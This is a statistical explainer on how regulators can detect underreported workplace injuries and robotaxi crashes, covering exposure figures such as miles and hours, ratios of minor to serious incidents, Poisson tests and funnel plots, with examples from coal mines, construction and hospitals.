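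The same application gives a company a reason to overstate its miles. Makers of ordinary-sized cars must complete at least 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can deploy commercially, so a company a few thousand miles short would gain from reporting more miles than it drove.

### Waymo's miles and Tesla's

A crash count without mileage cannot show whether a company's reports are complete. Suppose NHTSA has 12 crash reports from a robotaxi company whose peers report 4 crashes per million miles. If the company drove 3 million miles, its expected count is 12, the same number it reported. If it drove 6 million, its expected count is 24, and NHTSA has reason to ask why it received only 12.

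Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes its miles. In a 2024 study with Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, it counted liability claims over 25.3 million miles without a human driver and compared them with claims against human drivers in the same areas:

| | Waymo's claims | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's claims per million miles | Human drivers' claims per million miles |
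|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 0.36 | 3.1 |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 0.08 | 1.0 |

Claims give a better count of crashes than Waymo's own reports, because the person who files one wants money and has no reason to protect the company. But Waymo supplied the mileage. A later study by its employees, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles and estimated 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Reviewers could examine its methods, but they also had to trust Waymo's mileage figures.

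Even so, inflated mileage is unlikely to explain the result. Waymo's property damage rate would equal that of human drivers only if its cars had driven about 2.9 million miles instead of 25.3 million. An overstatement that large would be hard to reconcile with its fleet size and fares.

Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with company employees riding along as monitors. In February 2026 the news site Electrek counted 14 crashes in Tesla's reports to NHTSA and extrapolated from the company's investor figures that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles. That is about four times the rate Tesla estimates for the average American driver, which is one minor collision every 229,000 miles.

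Chance is an unlikely explanation, since 14 crashes in 800,000 miles are consistent with a true rate of roughly one per 34,000 to one per 105,000 miles. A mileage error would also have to be large, because the fleet would need to have driven 3.2 million miles to match the average driver. The stronger objection is that the federal order covers slow bumps that a human driver might never mention, as well as crashes that another driver caused. Tesla gave up its best defense by claiming the written descriptions of its crashes as confidential business information, which the order allows, because outsiders then could not sort the serious crashes from the trivial ones.

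Tesla's count may also have been incomplete. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had filed months late. The company attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection. Missing reports would make the true crash rate higher than Electrek's estimate.

### Contractor hours in coal mines

Contractors cause a different problem because their injuries and hours can be recorded in different places. MSHA records the total hours that each contractor works but not how many it works at each mine. Pappas and Mark (2011), in *A deeper look at contractor injuries in underground coal mines*, tried to work out the hours at each of ten large mines, using records from 1992 to 2007.

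They assumed that a contractor's hours were spread among mines in the same proportion as its injuries. One contractor had 15 of its 44 injuries (34 percent) at Mine A, so they assigned 34 percent of its 159,673 hours to Mine A. They did the same for every contractor at the mine and added up the hours.

At five of the ten mines, the estimated injury rate of contractors was more than twice that of the mine operator's own employees. Adding contractors to both injuries and hours raised the overall rate by at least 15 percent at three mines, by between 1 and 11 percent at six, and lowered it at one. The figures for Mine D, where the increase was largest, show how much depends on counting contractors consistently:

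| Where contractors are counted | Injuries | Hours | Injuries per 200,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither injuries nor hours | 184 | 7.9 million | 4.7 |
| Both | 272 | 9.7 million | 5.6 |
| Injuries only | 272 | 7.9 million | 6.9 |
| Hours only | 184 | 9.7 million | 3.8 |

If an operator counted contractors' hours but not their injuries, Mine D would look about a third safer than it was, even though every figure in the calculation was accurate.

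Because the method divides a contractor's hours among mines in proportion to its injuries, it gives the contractor the same injury rate at every mine. A mine that treated contractors badly, or persuaded them not to report injuries, would therefore not stand out. Pappas and Mark also point out that the estimate leaves out any contractor with no reported injuries at a mine, which makes the estimated hours too low.

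Across the industry, large contractors had higher injury rates than small ones, which Pappas and Mark had not expected. Contractors with more than a million hours accounted for 46 percent of contractor hours and 52 percent of contractor injuries. Small contractors may have been safer, but the smallest mining companies in Illinois were the worst at reporting injuries, so part of the difference may come from unreported injuries. Since about 2005, contractors and operators' employees have had similar injury rates, and the gaps at individual mines have probably narrowed too.

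### Other ways an exposure figure misleads

The simplest way to distort an incident rate is to overstate the activity. An employer can do this by accident, for example by counting paid leave as hours worked, and it lowers the rate just as safer work or unreported injuries would. At Mine J in the same study, contractors had an estimated rate of 3.3 injuries per 200,000 hours, compared with 15.0 for the operator's employees. The contractors may have had safer tasks, but the gap would also appear if both groups had the same true rate and the contractors had overstated their hours by a factor of about 4.5 or reported only 22 percent of their injuries.

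A company's crash rate can also mislead when it combines easy miles with hard ones. Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with its Autopilot driver assistance in the third quarter of 2025, compared with a national average of one every 702,000 miles. Drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile, while the national figure includes city streets. This difference can make a more dangerous system look safer. Suppose ordinary drivers have 5 crashes per million miles in cities and 1 on highways, and split their miles equally, for an average of 3.0. A system with twice the crash rate on both kinds of road, but 90 percent of its miles on highways, would average 2.8.

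Counting units sold causes a similar error with cars and insulin pumps. Many owners of cars with Level 2 assistance rarely switch it on, and NHTSA's order covers only crashes in which the system was engaged. Dividing those crashes by the number of equipped cars would make a rarely used system look safe.

Changing the unit of exposure can also change the ranking, as when longer trains raised railroads' accident rates per train-mile. Coal mining had a similar problem with rates per ton. David McAteer, a former head of MSHA, reported to West Virginia's governor in 2001 that nobody recorded how much coal contract workers produced. Because injuries couldn't be matched to tonnage, he concluded, accident rates per ton were badly skewed at companies with many contractors.

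Finally, a company can move risky work to another legal entity. Some coal companies hired a contractor to run an entire mine, and these mines had injury rates at least 40 percent above the national average. The owner's record left out both the injuries and the hours, so its rate could improve without anyone being safer. NHTSA's 2025 amendment creates a similar risk for driverless cars. When several companies are involved in a crash, only one has to report it, so the crash may appear under the software developer's name while the miles are recorded under the fleet operator's.

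### Checking the exposure figure

An agency can test most of these figures against records that companies keep for other reasons:

| Exposure figure | Record to compare it with | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | Payroll and tax records | Unpaid overtime and contractors |
| Contractors' hours at a site | Contractors' invoices and gate logs | Jobs billed at a fixed price |
| Automated miles | Odometer readings and the car's log of when the system was driving | Changes to the company's own logs |
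| Robotaxi miles | Fares charged to passengers | Miles driven without a passenger |
| Units in use | Repairs, refills and subscriptions | Units that need none of these |

Odometer readings give the maximum number of automated miles a fleet could have driven, and paid fares give the minimum. If a robotaxi fleet's odometers rose by 2 million miles in a quarter and passengers paid for 1.1 million, a claim of 3 million automated miles is false and a claim of 1.7 million is plausible. The data recorder that California requires doesn't help check mileage, because it only has to store the 30 seconds before a collision.

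The most useful check is a figure the company gave another agency for a different purpose, especially if the company had a reason to make that figure smaller. An employer that overstates its hours to lower its injury rate has no reason to overstate its payroll to the tax office or to its workers' compensation insurer, which charges by payroll. Large railroads report their hours to two agencies. In California, the Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi companies to carry paying passengers, collects data on their trips separately from the DMV. The mileage reported to the DMV is a weaker check on a crash rate, since the minimum test miles also give a company a reason to overstate its miles.

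None of these comparisons fixes a mismatch between injuries and hours. To fix it, the agency has to require both to be reported by site, whoever employs the workers. When Pappas and Mark were writing, a bill before Congress would have made mine operators responsible for reporting on nearly everyone who worked at their mines.

Outside records can also provide a check on the crash count. From July 2026, California police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when an automated car appears to break a traffic law, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. A company with many notices per mile but few reported crashes would deserve a closer look.

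### Why the two kinds of targeting pull in opposite directions

Overstating exposure makes a dangerous firm look safe, but it makes a silent firm look even more silent, because its expected count rises while its reports stay the same. Take a robotaxi company that had 30 crashes in 5 million miles, in an industry where the usual rate is 4 per million:

| Crashes reported | Miles claimed | Crashes per million miles | Expected count | Likely result |
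|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 million | 6.0 | 20 | Inspection for a high rate |
| 20 | 5 million | 4.0 | 20 | No inspection |
| 30 | 7.5 million | 4.0 | 30 | No inspection |
| 20 | 10 million | 2.0 | 40 | Inspection for a low rate |

An agency that inspects only firms with high crash rates gives a company a reason to claim more miles, which lowers its rate. If the agency inspects only firms with low rates, a company that hides crashes has a reason to claim fewer miles. If it inspects both, the company can still aim for an average rate, as with injury reports.

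The company in the third row reports every crash but lowers its crash rate by adding 2.5 million miles to its reported mileage. A records inspection of the kind OSHA used would show that its crash reports were complete, and only a check of its odometers would reveal the extra miles.

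## Comparing minor incidents with serious ones

An agency that doubts a company's reported hours or mileage can instead use the severity ratio, which is the number of minor incidents the company reports for each serious one. Deaths and amputations are hard to hide because hospitals and families know about them, while only the worker and a supervisor may know about a sprain. If a firm reports a normal number of serious incidents but very few minor ones, it is probably not recording the minor ones.

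### Why exposure cancels out

Each count is a product of three things:

minor reports = minor incident rate × exposure × completeness for minor incidents

serious reports = serious incident rate × exposure × completeness for serious incidents

Exposure is the same in both lines, so it disappears when one is divided by the other:

severity ratio = (minor rate ÷ serious rate) × (minor completeness ÷ serious completeness)

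If a firm and its peers have the same actual mix of minor and serious incidents, and all of them report every serious incident, dividing the firm's severity ratio by its peers' shows how completely it reports minor incidents relative to them. As in a comparison of rates, a firm that omits the same share of minor incidents as its peers will look normal.

The table shows five invented firms that each claim a million hours of work. At their peers' rates, each would report 4 serious and 200 minor incidents.

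| Firm | Serious reports | Minor reports | Minor reports as share of expected count | Severity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and honest | 1 | 50 | 25% | 50 |
| Honest, but claims four times its true hours | 1 | 50 | 25% | 50 |
| Average danger, omits most minor incidents | 4 | 40 | 20% | 10 |
| Average danger, omits most incidents of both kinds | 1 | 40 | 20% | 40 |
| Twice as dangerous, omits half its minor incidents | 8 | 200 | 100% | 25 |

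Comparing minor incident rates flags the first four firms, two of which report everything. It misses the fifth, which reports just enough minor incidents to look average. The severity ratio flags the third and fifth firms, both of which hide minor incidents. It misses the fourth, which omits minor and serious incidents in similar proportions and so keeps a normal ratio.

NHTSA could calculate such a ratio for robotaxi companies without knowing their mileage, because it receives reports of both minor and serious crashes. It could not do so for Level 2 driver assistance, because companies now report only serious crashes.

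Exposure cancels out of the ratio of minor to serious incidents only if both counts cover the same activity. If a mine's record includes contractors' deaths but not their sprains, its ratio will be too low even if its own staff report everything.

### Four serious incidents and forty minor ones

The third firm in the table has 4 serious incidents and 40 minor ones, while its peers report 50 minor incidents for each serious one. At that ratio, it would have had 4 × 50 = 200 minor incidents, so it appears to have reported a fifth of them.

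Chance is an unlikely explanation. At the peers' ratio, one incident in 51 is serious, so a firm with 44 incidents would average about 0.9 serious ones and would have 4 or more only about 1 percent of the time. However, an agency that checked 1,000 honest firms of this size would still find about ten with 4 or more.

The size of the shortfall is much less certain. With so few serious cases, the 95 percent interval for the firm's underlying ratio runs from about 4 to 38. The share of minor incidents it reports could therefore be anywhere from 7 to 77 percent of its peers' share. If the firm had happened to have 1 serious incident instead of 4, its expected count of minor incidents would have been 50, and its 40 reports would not have looked suspicious.

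### Construction deaths and injuries by state

*States with low non-fatal injury rates have high fatality rates and vice-versa* (Mendeloff and Burns, 2013) compared construction injuries across US states, using federal data for 2003 to 2005 and 2006 to 2008. According to RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012), the states with few reported injuries and many deaths were Alabama, Arkansas, Georgia, Kentucky, Louisiana and Tennessee. States with the opposite pattern included California, Oregon, Washington and Wisconsin, where workers tended to have stronger unions, higher wages and better compensation benefits.

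The later study by Mendeloff and Gray covered 24 states from 1996 to 2014 and found a correlation of −0.37 between the fatality rate and the DART rate. With only 24 states, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. The correlation was stronger, at about −0.45, in each half of the period. Georgia had half of Wisconsin's DART rate and 2.5 times its fatality rate, so it had a fifth as many reported DART cases per death.

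Because deaths and minor injuries can have different causes, Mendeloff and Gray left out deaths from highway crashes and violence, which make up 25 to 30 percent of construction deaths but only about 5 percent of DART cases. They also repeated the analysis for specialty trade contractors alone, in case some states had more heavy construction, and found a stronger negative correlation. If the causes were unrelated, the correlation would be near zero, not negative.

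Mendeloff and Gray think employers who suppress injury reports are often less committed to safety. The compensation system may also affect reporting. In states where workers wait seven days for benefits, reported injury rates are 30 to 40 percent lower than in states where the wait is three days. A construction firm in a seven-day state could therefore have a low severity ratio because its workers see little reason to report a sprain. An agency should compare the firm with others in the same state.

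### Union and non-union coal mines

Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, applied the same idea to individual mines, comparing union and non-union mines in a sample of 2,635 underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. Her statistical model controlled for hours worked, mine size, location and other characteristics.

With a Stanford physician, she defined a group of "traumatic" injuries that are hard to hide or dispute, including amputations, fractures, burns, cuts and deaths. The remaining injuries, such as repetitive strain, often depend on what the miner says about symptoms. She reasoned that if non-union mines underreported more, union mines would look safest when she counted deaths, and progressively less safe as she counted injuries that were easier to leave out. That is what she found:

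| Type of injury | Rate at union mines compared with non-union mines |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 65% lower |
| Traumatic injuries, including deaths | 24% lower |
| All injuries | 15% higher |
| Non-traumatic injuries | 35% higher |

The difference in total injuries between union and non-union mines became insignificant after adjusting for confidential data on the mines' geology and ownership. Among the largest quarter of mines, union and non-union mines had the same overall injury rate, but the union mines had 30 percent fewer traumatic injuries and 69 percent fewer deaths.

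These figures give a rough estimate of how much non-union mines left out. Union mines reported 2.3 non-traumatic injuries for each traumatic one, and non-union mines reported 1.4. If the union ratio is right for both, non-union mines were about 60 percent as likely as union mines to report a non-traumatic injury. Morantz's adjusted rates give 57 percent. Using deaths instead of traumatic injuries gives only 26 percent. This lower figure may mean that non-union mines also left out some fractures and cuts, or that their accidents were more often fatal. The estimate for deaths is also imprecise, ranging from 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths at union mines.

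Union mines may not be a fair standard. Some researchers suspect that unions encourage exaggerated claims, which would make the ratio at union mines too high. Union miners were also older, with a median age of 51 in 2010 against 45.5 for other miners, and may really have had more worn joints and bad backs. Morantz had no data on the ages of workers at each mine and could not rule out such differences.

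*The Impact of Contract Operations on Safety in Underground Coal Mines* also used traumatic injuries, in Kentucky mines from 1999 to 2013. Mines run by contractors with 15 or fewer full-time workers reported a traumatic injury rate 57 percent higher than similar mines run by their owners. Larger contractor-run mines did not have a significantly higher rate. The abstract gives no rate for other injuries, so it provides only half of the comparison between minor and serious injuries. If the small contractor-run mines reported other injuries at the same rate as their peers, their ratio of other injuries to traumatic ones would be about a third lower, and their records would be worth checking.

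### Recessions and workers who fear dismissal

Workers as well as employers can leave minor injuries unreported. *Are recessions good for workplace safety?* (Boone and van Ours, 2006) examines two explanations for why reported accidents fall in recessions. One is that work becomes safer because people work shorter hours and firms hire fewer beginners. The other is that workers hide minor injuries because they fear that reporting them would make them more likely to be dismissed when new jobs are hard to find. If work became safer, deaths should fall too.

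They tested this on 314 observations from 16 rich countries between 1975 and 2001, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for each country's own trend. When unemployment rose by 10 percent (from 5 to 5.5 percent of the workforce, for example), reported non-fatal accidents fell by about 3 percent, while deaths barely changed. Working hours and employment growth had no significant effect on non-fatal accidents or deaths. The effect of unemployment was weaker in countries with generous unemployment benefits, where people lose less income when they lose a job.

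Boone, van Ours and colleagues (2011) studied data on individual Austrian workers in *Recessions Are Bad for Workplace Safety*. They found that workers who had reported an accident were more likely to be fired later. Workers were also less likely to report a moderate accident when dismissals at their firm seemed probable. A firm's severity ratio can therefore fall during layoffs even if no manager alters the log.

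The international study also tests whether the severity ratio is stable. If it were, a 10 percent rise in the fatal accident rate would come with a 10 percent rise in the non-fatal rate. In Boone and van Ours's preferred estimate, the non-fatal rate rose by only about 2 percent. Part of the reason may be that deaths are few and vary by chance, which weakens any measured link. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a country's deaths as a precise guide to how many minor accidents to expect.

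### Measuring severity without hours

MSHA does not know how many hours miners spend near each type of machine, so nobody can calculate injury rates by machine type. Coleman and Kerkering, in *Measuring mining safety with injury statistics*, instead compared the severity of the reported injuries. For each case they added the days the miner missed, the days on restricted work and a standard number of days for permanent harm, which is 6,000 for a death. They then fitted a curve to these totals to estimate the probability that a case would exceed any given number of days.

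The researchers applied the method to underground mines from 2000 to 2004. The probability that a case led to more than 10 lost days was 0.52 in coal mines and 0.35 in metal and other mines. The curve fitted to the coal data failed a standard test of fit, but they kept it because it looked close to the data and because, with 19,236 cases, even a small misfit fails the test. They also compared injuries from one type of coal-cutting machine in 2001–2002 and 2003–2004. Average losses were about 8 percent higher in the later period, but the difference was not statistically significant.

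Coleman and Kerkering treated severe cases as a sign of danger and did not use the method to look for underreporting. But a mine that leaves out sprains also raises the average severity of its recorded cases. Coal mines may have had worse injuries than metal mines, or they may have recorded fewer of the mild ones.

A severity ratio calculated from their data suggests the opposite. Coal mines reported 204 non-fatal injuries for each death and the other mines 129, so the other mines seem to be underreporting minor injuries. Those mines had only 22 deaths, so chance could explain much of the gap. Still, an agency could have suspected a different group of mines depending on which measure it used.

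Death rates can also help interpret a trend in injury rates. In December 1986 MSHA clarified its reporting rules and stepped up enforcement, and reports of lost-time injuries rose by 20 to 40 percent. The injury rate at coal mines then fell steadily from 1989 to 2004, which could have meant that mines were underreporting again. Coleman and Kerkering thought this less likely because the death rate had also fallen. Their inference is reasonable, but better roof supports could reduce deaths while mines still left minor injuries out of their reports.

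### The accident pyramid

The idea that serious accidents come with a predictable number of minor ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American safety pioneer of the 1930s. His "safety triangle", also called the accident pyramid, has a few severe incidents at the top and many minor ones below. Safety managers came to treat it as a rule that incidents follow this pattern and that minor and severe incidents have similar causes. In 1966 Frank Bird and George Germain proposed a new triangle with different ratios, and other researchers later proposed their own.

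Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested the first part on 13 years of data from more than 25,000 mining establishments. A follow-up for the mining industry, *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), concluded that less severe incidents at a mine can predict deaths there in a later year, with significant caveats. This supports the severity ratio to some extent, since it suggests that minor and fatal accidents share some causes. It does not mean that the ratio is the same everywhere. The mining data in the other two studies give very different figures:

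| Underground mines | Non-fatal injuries reported | Deaths | Non-fatal injuries per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union coal mines, 1993–2010 | 29,251 | 75 | 390 |
| Non-union coal mines, 1993–2010 | 48,498 | 278 | 174 |
| All coal mines, 2000–2004 | 19,142 | 94 | 204 |
| Metal and other mines, 2000–2004 | 2,842 | 22 | 129 |

An agency has to estimate the expected ratio of minor to serious incidents from firms that do the same work, preferably firms whose logs inspectors have already rebuilt from medical files. Using a textbook ratio could lead it to flag most of an industry or none of it.

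### Honest firms with low ratios, and dishonest firms with normal ones

Even within one industry, hazards differ in severity. A roofing contractor has more falls from height than a firm that fits kitchens, and a larger share of its injuries will be fatal. If a firm doesn't supply harnesses, falls that would have caused bruises can kill. This lowers the firm's severity ratio even if its log is complete, so it needs a safety inspection more than a records inspection.

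Some firms are better than others at preventing minor injuries. Suppose a nursing home buys hoists for lifting patients and cuts its back strains from 50 a year to 10, but still has 1 serious injury a year from assaults or falls. Its ratio of minor to serious injuries drops from 50 to 10, just as it would if the home had stopped recording 40 strains a year. An inspector could tell the two cases apart by checking the purchase records and asking the staff.

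A dishonest firm can also restore a normal ratio by understating severity. If the firm with 4 serious and 40 minor incidents records 3 of the serious ones as minor, it has 1 serious and 43 minor, and its expected count of minor incidents falls to 50. Three of the railroads GAO visited understated severity on a large scale by reporting too few lost workdays. An unusually high ratio of minor to serious incidents can therefore also be a warning. Sherwood Forest Hospitals came much closer to CQC's expected count for all incidents than for deaths and severe injuries, which could mean its staff graded harm too lightly.

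The serious category should contain incidents that are hard to hide because someone outside the firm also records them, such as deaths, amputations and hospital admissions. But the harder an incident is to hide, the rarer it usually is. In Morantz's data, the average mine had a death about once in 28 years, and the mines were active for less than four years on average. Traumatic injuries happened about three times a year at the average mine, which is often enough to calculate a ratio over several years, but they include cuts that a mine could leave unreported. For a company with many sites, an agency can add up the deaths and minor injuries across its sites, but the total may not reveal a single site that hides its injuries.

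## What the statistics can show about a firm with little exposure

A firm with few workers or few miles will have few incidents of any kind, serious or minor, so chance has a large effect on its count. *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* illustrates this with a 20-sided die that has one black face. In 20 throws, the black face should come up once on average, but about 36 percent of the time it will not come up at all. In 1,000 throws, it should come up about 50 times, and it is practically impossible for it never to appear. An agency that receives no reports from a firm therefore needs to know whether the firm has enough workers or miles to make a count of zero unlikely by chance.

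### When zero reports is surprising

The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, suits injuries because a firm works thousands of hours and each hour carries a tiny risk. Under this model, the chance that a firm has no incidents to report in a year is e^−E, where E is the expected count. Dividing the year into n short periods gives each a chance E/n of an incident. The chance of no incident in any of them is (1 − E/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^−E as the periods get shorter.

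An honest firm with an expected count of 1 therefore has a 37 percent chance of reporting no cases. The chance is 14 percent at an expected count of 2, 5 percent at 3, and 1 percent at 4.6. If the usual rate is 2 cases per 100 workers a year, a year with no reported cases is surprising at the 5 percent level only for a firm with about 150 workers or more, and at the 1 percent level only for one with about 230 or more. An honest site with 20 workers would report no cases in two years out of three, so OSHA's low-rate sample could include many small sites that had low rates by chance.

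*Does OSHA's Injury Tracking Application Data Provide Reliable Representation* examined the yearly summaries that employers submitted to OSHA for 2016 to 2022 and found that, on average, 35.8 percent showed no injuries. After the researchers removed entries with impossible or implausible figures, which made up 12.9 percent of the total, the share was still 29.5 percent.

Most of the removed errors were in headcounts and hours. If a site with an expected count of 1 reports no injuries and enters ten times its true hours, its expected count becomes 10, and the apparent chance that an honest site would report zero drops from 37 percent to 1 in 22,000.

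The study also presents its results as an argument against the usual concern about underreporting, because the cleaning removed only about 2.4 percent of the injuries. That figure doesn't support the argument, because the researchers could find entries with too many hours but not injuries that employers never recorded.

### The chance of catching a firm that reports half its incidents

A test for low counts has to avoid flagging honest firms and catch firms that underreport. The probability that it catches a firm that underreports is called its power.

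Suppose a firm's expected count is 10, and the agency questions any such firm that files 4 reports or fewer. An honest firm will fall that low about 3 percent of the time. A firm that reports half its incidents will average 5 reports, and the agency will catch it only about 44 percent of the time. If the expected count is 40, the agency can set the cutoff at 28 with the same risk to honest firms, and it will catch 97 percent of the firms that report half.

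| Expected count | Agency questions firms that file | Honest firms questioned | Firms that report 75% | Firms that report 50% | Firms that report 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 reports | 5% | 11% | 22% | 47% |
| 10 | 4 or fewer | 3% | 13% | 44% | 89% |
| 40 | 28 or fewer | 3% | 40% | 97% | over 99% |

The agency can catch about 80 percent of the firms that report half their incidents if each firm's expected count is about 25 incidents, or 1,250 workers at 2 cases per 100. Even an expected count of 40 is too small to catch most firms that leave out a quarter of their incidents.

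Unusually low counts are also harder to detect than unusually high ones. With an expected count of 10, an honest firm files 17 or more reports about 3 percent of the time, while a firm with twice the usual rate does so 78 percent of the time. A similar test for low counts detects a firm with half the usual rate only 44 percent of the time. *Observed to expected or logistic regression to identify hospitals* found the same asymmetry in tests of hospital mortality. The power to identify hospitals with unusually low mortality ranged from below 0.1 for small hospitals to around 0.7 for large ones, compared with about 0.2 to 0.8 for unusually high mortality.

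Drug companies have tested this kind of screening on the sites that run their clinical trials. Doctors at each site must report adverse events, meaning harm to patients during the trial, but some sites leave events out. *An Open-Source R Package for Detection of Adverse Events Under-Reporting* (Koneswarakantha, Adyanthaya and colleagues, 2024) describes software that compares a site's average number of events per patient with the averages of groups drawn at random from all the trial's patients. The software flags the site if few of the random groups have an average as low as the site's.

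Roche simulated underreporting at one site at a time in its current trials. The software flagged 21 percent of the sites that left out a quarter of their events, 49 percent of those that left out half, and 70 percent of those that left out three-quarters. It wrongly flagged 1.4 percent of honest sites. In an idealized trial with about 100 events per site, it flagged 98 percent of the sites that left out half. These figures are close to what we would expect from the Poisson calculation for moderate and large counts.

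Merck got worse results when it tried the software on real sites with documented reporting failures. The software flagged only 20 percent of them across Merck's trials. At 30 percent of the sites, the average number of events was above the trial average, so no test for low counts could have found them.

### Funnel plots and their limits

Agencies often compare many organizations at once on a funnel plot. *Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling Using Funnel Plots* lists its four components: an indicator, a target, a measure of precision, and control limits. For incident reports, the indicator could be each firm's reported count divided by its expected count, with a target of 1 and the expected count as the measure of precision. The control limits are two curves that mark how far an honest, average firm is likely to stray from the target by chance. They form a funnel because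 they are far apart for small firms and close together for large ones.

Most funnel plots have 95 percent and 99.8 percent limits. An average firm should fall outside the first about one time in 20 and outside the second about one time in 500, with half of those cases on the low side. With an expected count of 10, a firm falls below the lower 95 percent limit if it files 3 reports or fewer, and below the lower 99.8 percent limit if it files 1 or none. With an expected count of 40, the cutoffs are 27 and 21 reports. A firm that reports nothing is still inside the 95 percent limits if its expected count is below about 3.7, and inside the 99.8 percent limits if it is below about 6.9, so a firm this small can conceal every incident and stay inside the funnel.

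How an agency calculates the limits can matter a good deal for small firms. Seaton and Manktelow (2012) compared three common methods in *The probability of being identified as an outlier*. One uses an "exact" confidence interval, which gives the range of underlying rates that are plausible given the count. When the expected count is 1, this method puts the lower limit just above zero, so any organization with no events falls below it. An average organization would have no events 37 percent of the time, and would fall below the limit each time, even with the supposedly strict 99.8 percent limits. Seaton and Manktelow recommend prediction limits instead, which are based on the counts that an average organization would produce.

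Prediction limits cannot be exact either, because the number of reports is always a whole number. With an expected count of 10, the chance of 3 reports or fewer is 1.0 percent and the chance of 4 or fewer is 2.9 percent, so no cutoff gives exactly 2.5 percent. In a second paper, *Specifying the Probability Characteristics of Funnel Plot Control Limits* (2012), Manktelow and Seaton tried three ways of drawing a smooth line between the possible values. They applied them to deaths of very premature babies by health district in two English regions. The three methods put zero, one and three districts above the upper limit. The limits never differed by more than one death, but for a small district one death decided whether it was an outlier.

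An agency that screens many firms will also flag many by chance. If it uses the 95 percent limits on 1,000 honest firms of average danger, up to 25 will fall below the lower limit. The 99.8 percent limits would reduce that to about one, but they would miss more firms that underreport. A firm that reports half its incidents would fall below the stricter limit only 4 percent of the time if its expected count were 10, and 64 percent of the time if it were 40.

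### Honest firms that differ

These calculations all assume that honest firms in a peer group have the same true rate, but they rarely do. One nursing home may have more patients who need lifting than another, and one warehouse may have newer forklifts. Statisticians call the extra variation from such differences overdispersion.

Variation beyond chance can account for most of the apparent outliers. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compared 41 hospitals on a funnel plot and at first found several outside the limits. The variation between the hospitals was about 4.4 times what chance alone would produce. Allowing for this made the limits about twice as wide, and only two hospitals remained outside, one above and one below.

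Another correction treats the differences between honest firms as a fixed spread that more data will not reduce. The funnel's limits then become nearly parallel as volume grows, according to REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research. Regulators have had such methods for some time. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues worked with staff at the Care Quality Commission on the statistics of rating and screening hospitals in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (2012).

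Variation in honest firms' true rates can severely weaken a search for underreporters. Suppose these rates average 2 cases per 100 workers and follow a gamma distribution, a common model for positive quantities that vary. With a shape of 4, the standard deviation is 1, and 95 percent of firms have true rates between about 0.5 and 4.4. Honest firms with 2,000 workers would then average 40 cases. A cutoff of 28 reports would flag 33 percent of them, compared with 3 percent if their true rates were all 2. The agency could get back to about 3 percent by lowering the cutoff to 10, but it would then catch only 19 percent of firms that report half their incidents.

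More exposure would hardly help. Even with unlimited hours, which would eliminate chance, the agency would catch only about 20 percent of the underreporting firms. A firm with an average true rate that reports half its incidents has a reported rate of 1, and many honest firms in this industry have true rates that low. The agency would do better to compare firms whose work is more similar, which would narrow the spread of true rates.

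In practice an agency sees only the spread of reported rates, which includes differences in how completely firms report. If it widens the limits to fit that spread, it treats common underreporting as normal. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, a Dutch study of intensive care units, makes a similar point about deaths. Units inside widened limits may still differ systematically, so falling inside the funnel is weak evidence that a unit is like the others.

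### Adding up several years

The simplest remedy for small counts is to combine several years. Suppose a firm has an expected count of 10 incidents a year but reports only half its incidents throughout. If its peers have similar true rates, combining four years raises the expected count to 40 and the chance of catching the firm from 44 to 97 percent.

A short period may have too few predicted cases to analyze. CDC does not calculate its ratio of observed to predicted infections when the predicted number is below 1.0. *Applying the standardized infection ratio for reporting surgical site infections* applied this rule to quarterly data from an Australian hospital network from 2013 to 2019. The median hospital had a calculable ratio above zero in 89 percent of quarters for heart bypass surgery and in 0 percent for hip replacements. For hip replacements, the median hospital had no infections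 in 67 percent of quarters.

Pooling years works poorly if the firm's reporting has changed. Suppose the firm reported everything for three years and then left out half in the fourth. Over the four years it would file 35 reports on average, against an expected 40, and the agency would catch it only about 13 percent of the time. Testing the last year alone would raise that to 44 percent. An agency could run both tests, but it would get more false alarms.

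The most widely quoted estimate of how much data it takes to get a stable rate comes from construction. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examines the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), which uses the same formula as the DART rate but includes every injury that an employer must log. The study fitted statistical models to monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours from ten construction companies, and tested how well each company's past rates predicted its later ones. It concluded that the rate was 96 to 98 percent random, and that predicting it reasonably well took at least 100 months of data.

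They also calculated that a company with 5 injuries in 1 million hours, a rate of 1.0, could plausibly have an underlying rate anywhere from 0.43 to 2.34. At the same rate, the company would need about 300 million hours to narrow that range to between 0.95 and 1.05. In one of their examples, a company has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours and another has 24 in 6 million, for rates of 1.4 and 0.8. The first looks nearly twice as dangerous, but if the two were equally safe, its rate would still exceed the other's by at least that much about 13 percent of the time.

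The claim that injury rates are almost entirely random is based on how badly the models predicted each company's monthly rates. It doesn't rule out lasting differences between companies, since one can be consistently three times as dangerous as another even if both have unpredictable months. The paper's total of 3.26 trillion hours is also implausible, because over 15 years it would mean about 11 million full-time workers at each of the ten companies, and the paper refers to both 15 and 17 years of data. These problems don't affect the precision figures, which follow from the arithmetic of rare events and don't depend on this dataset.

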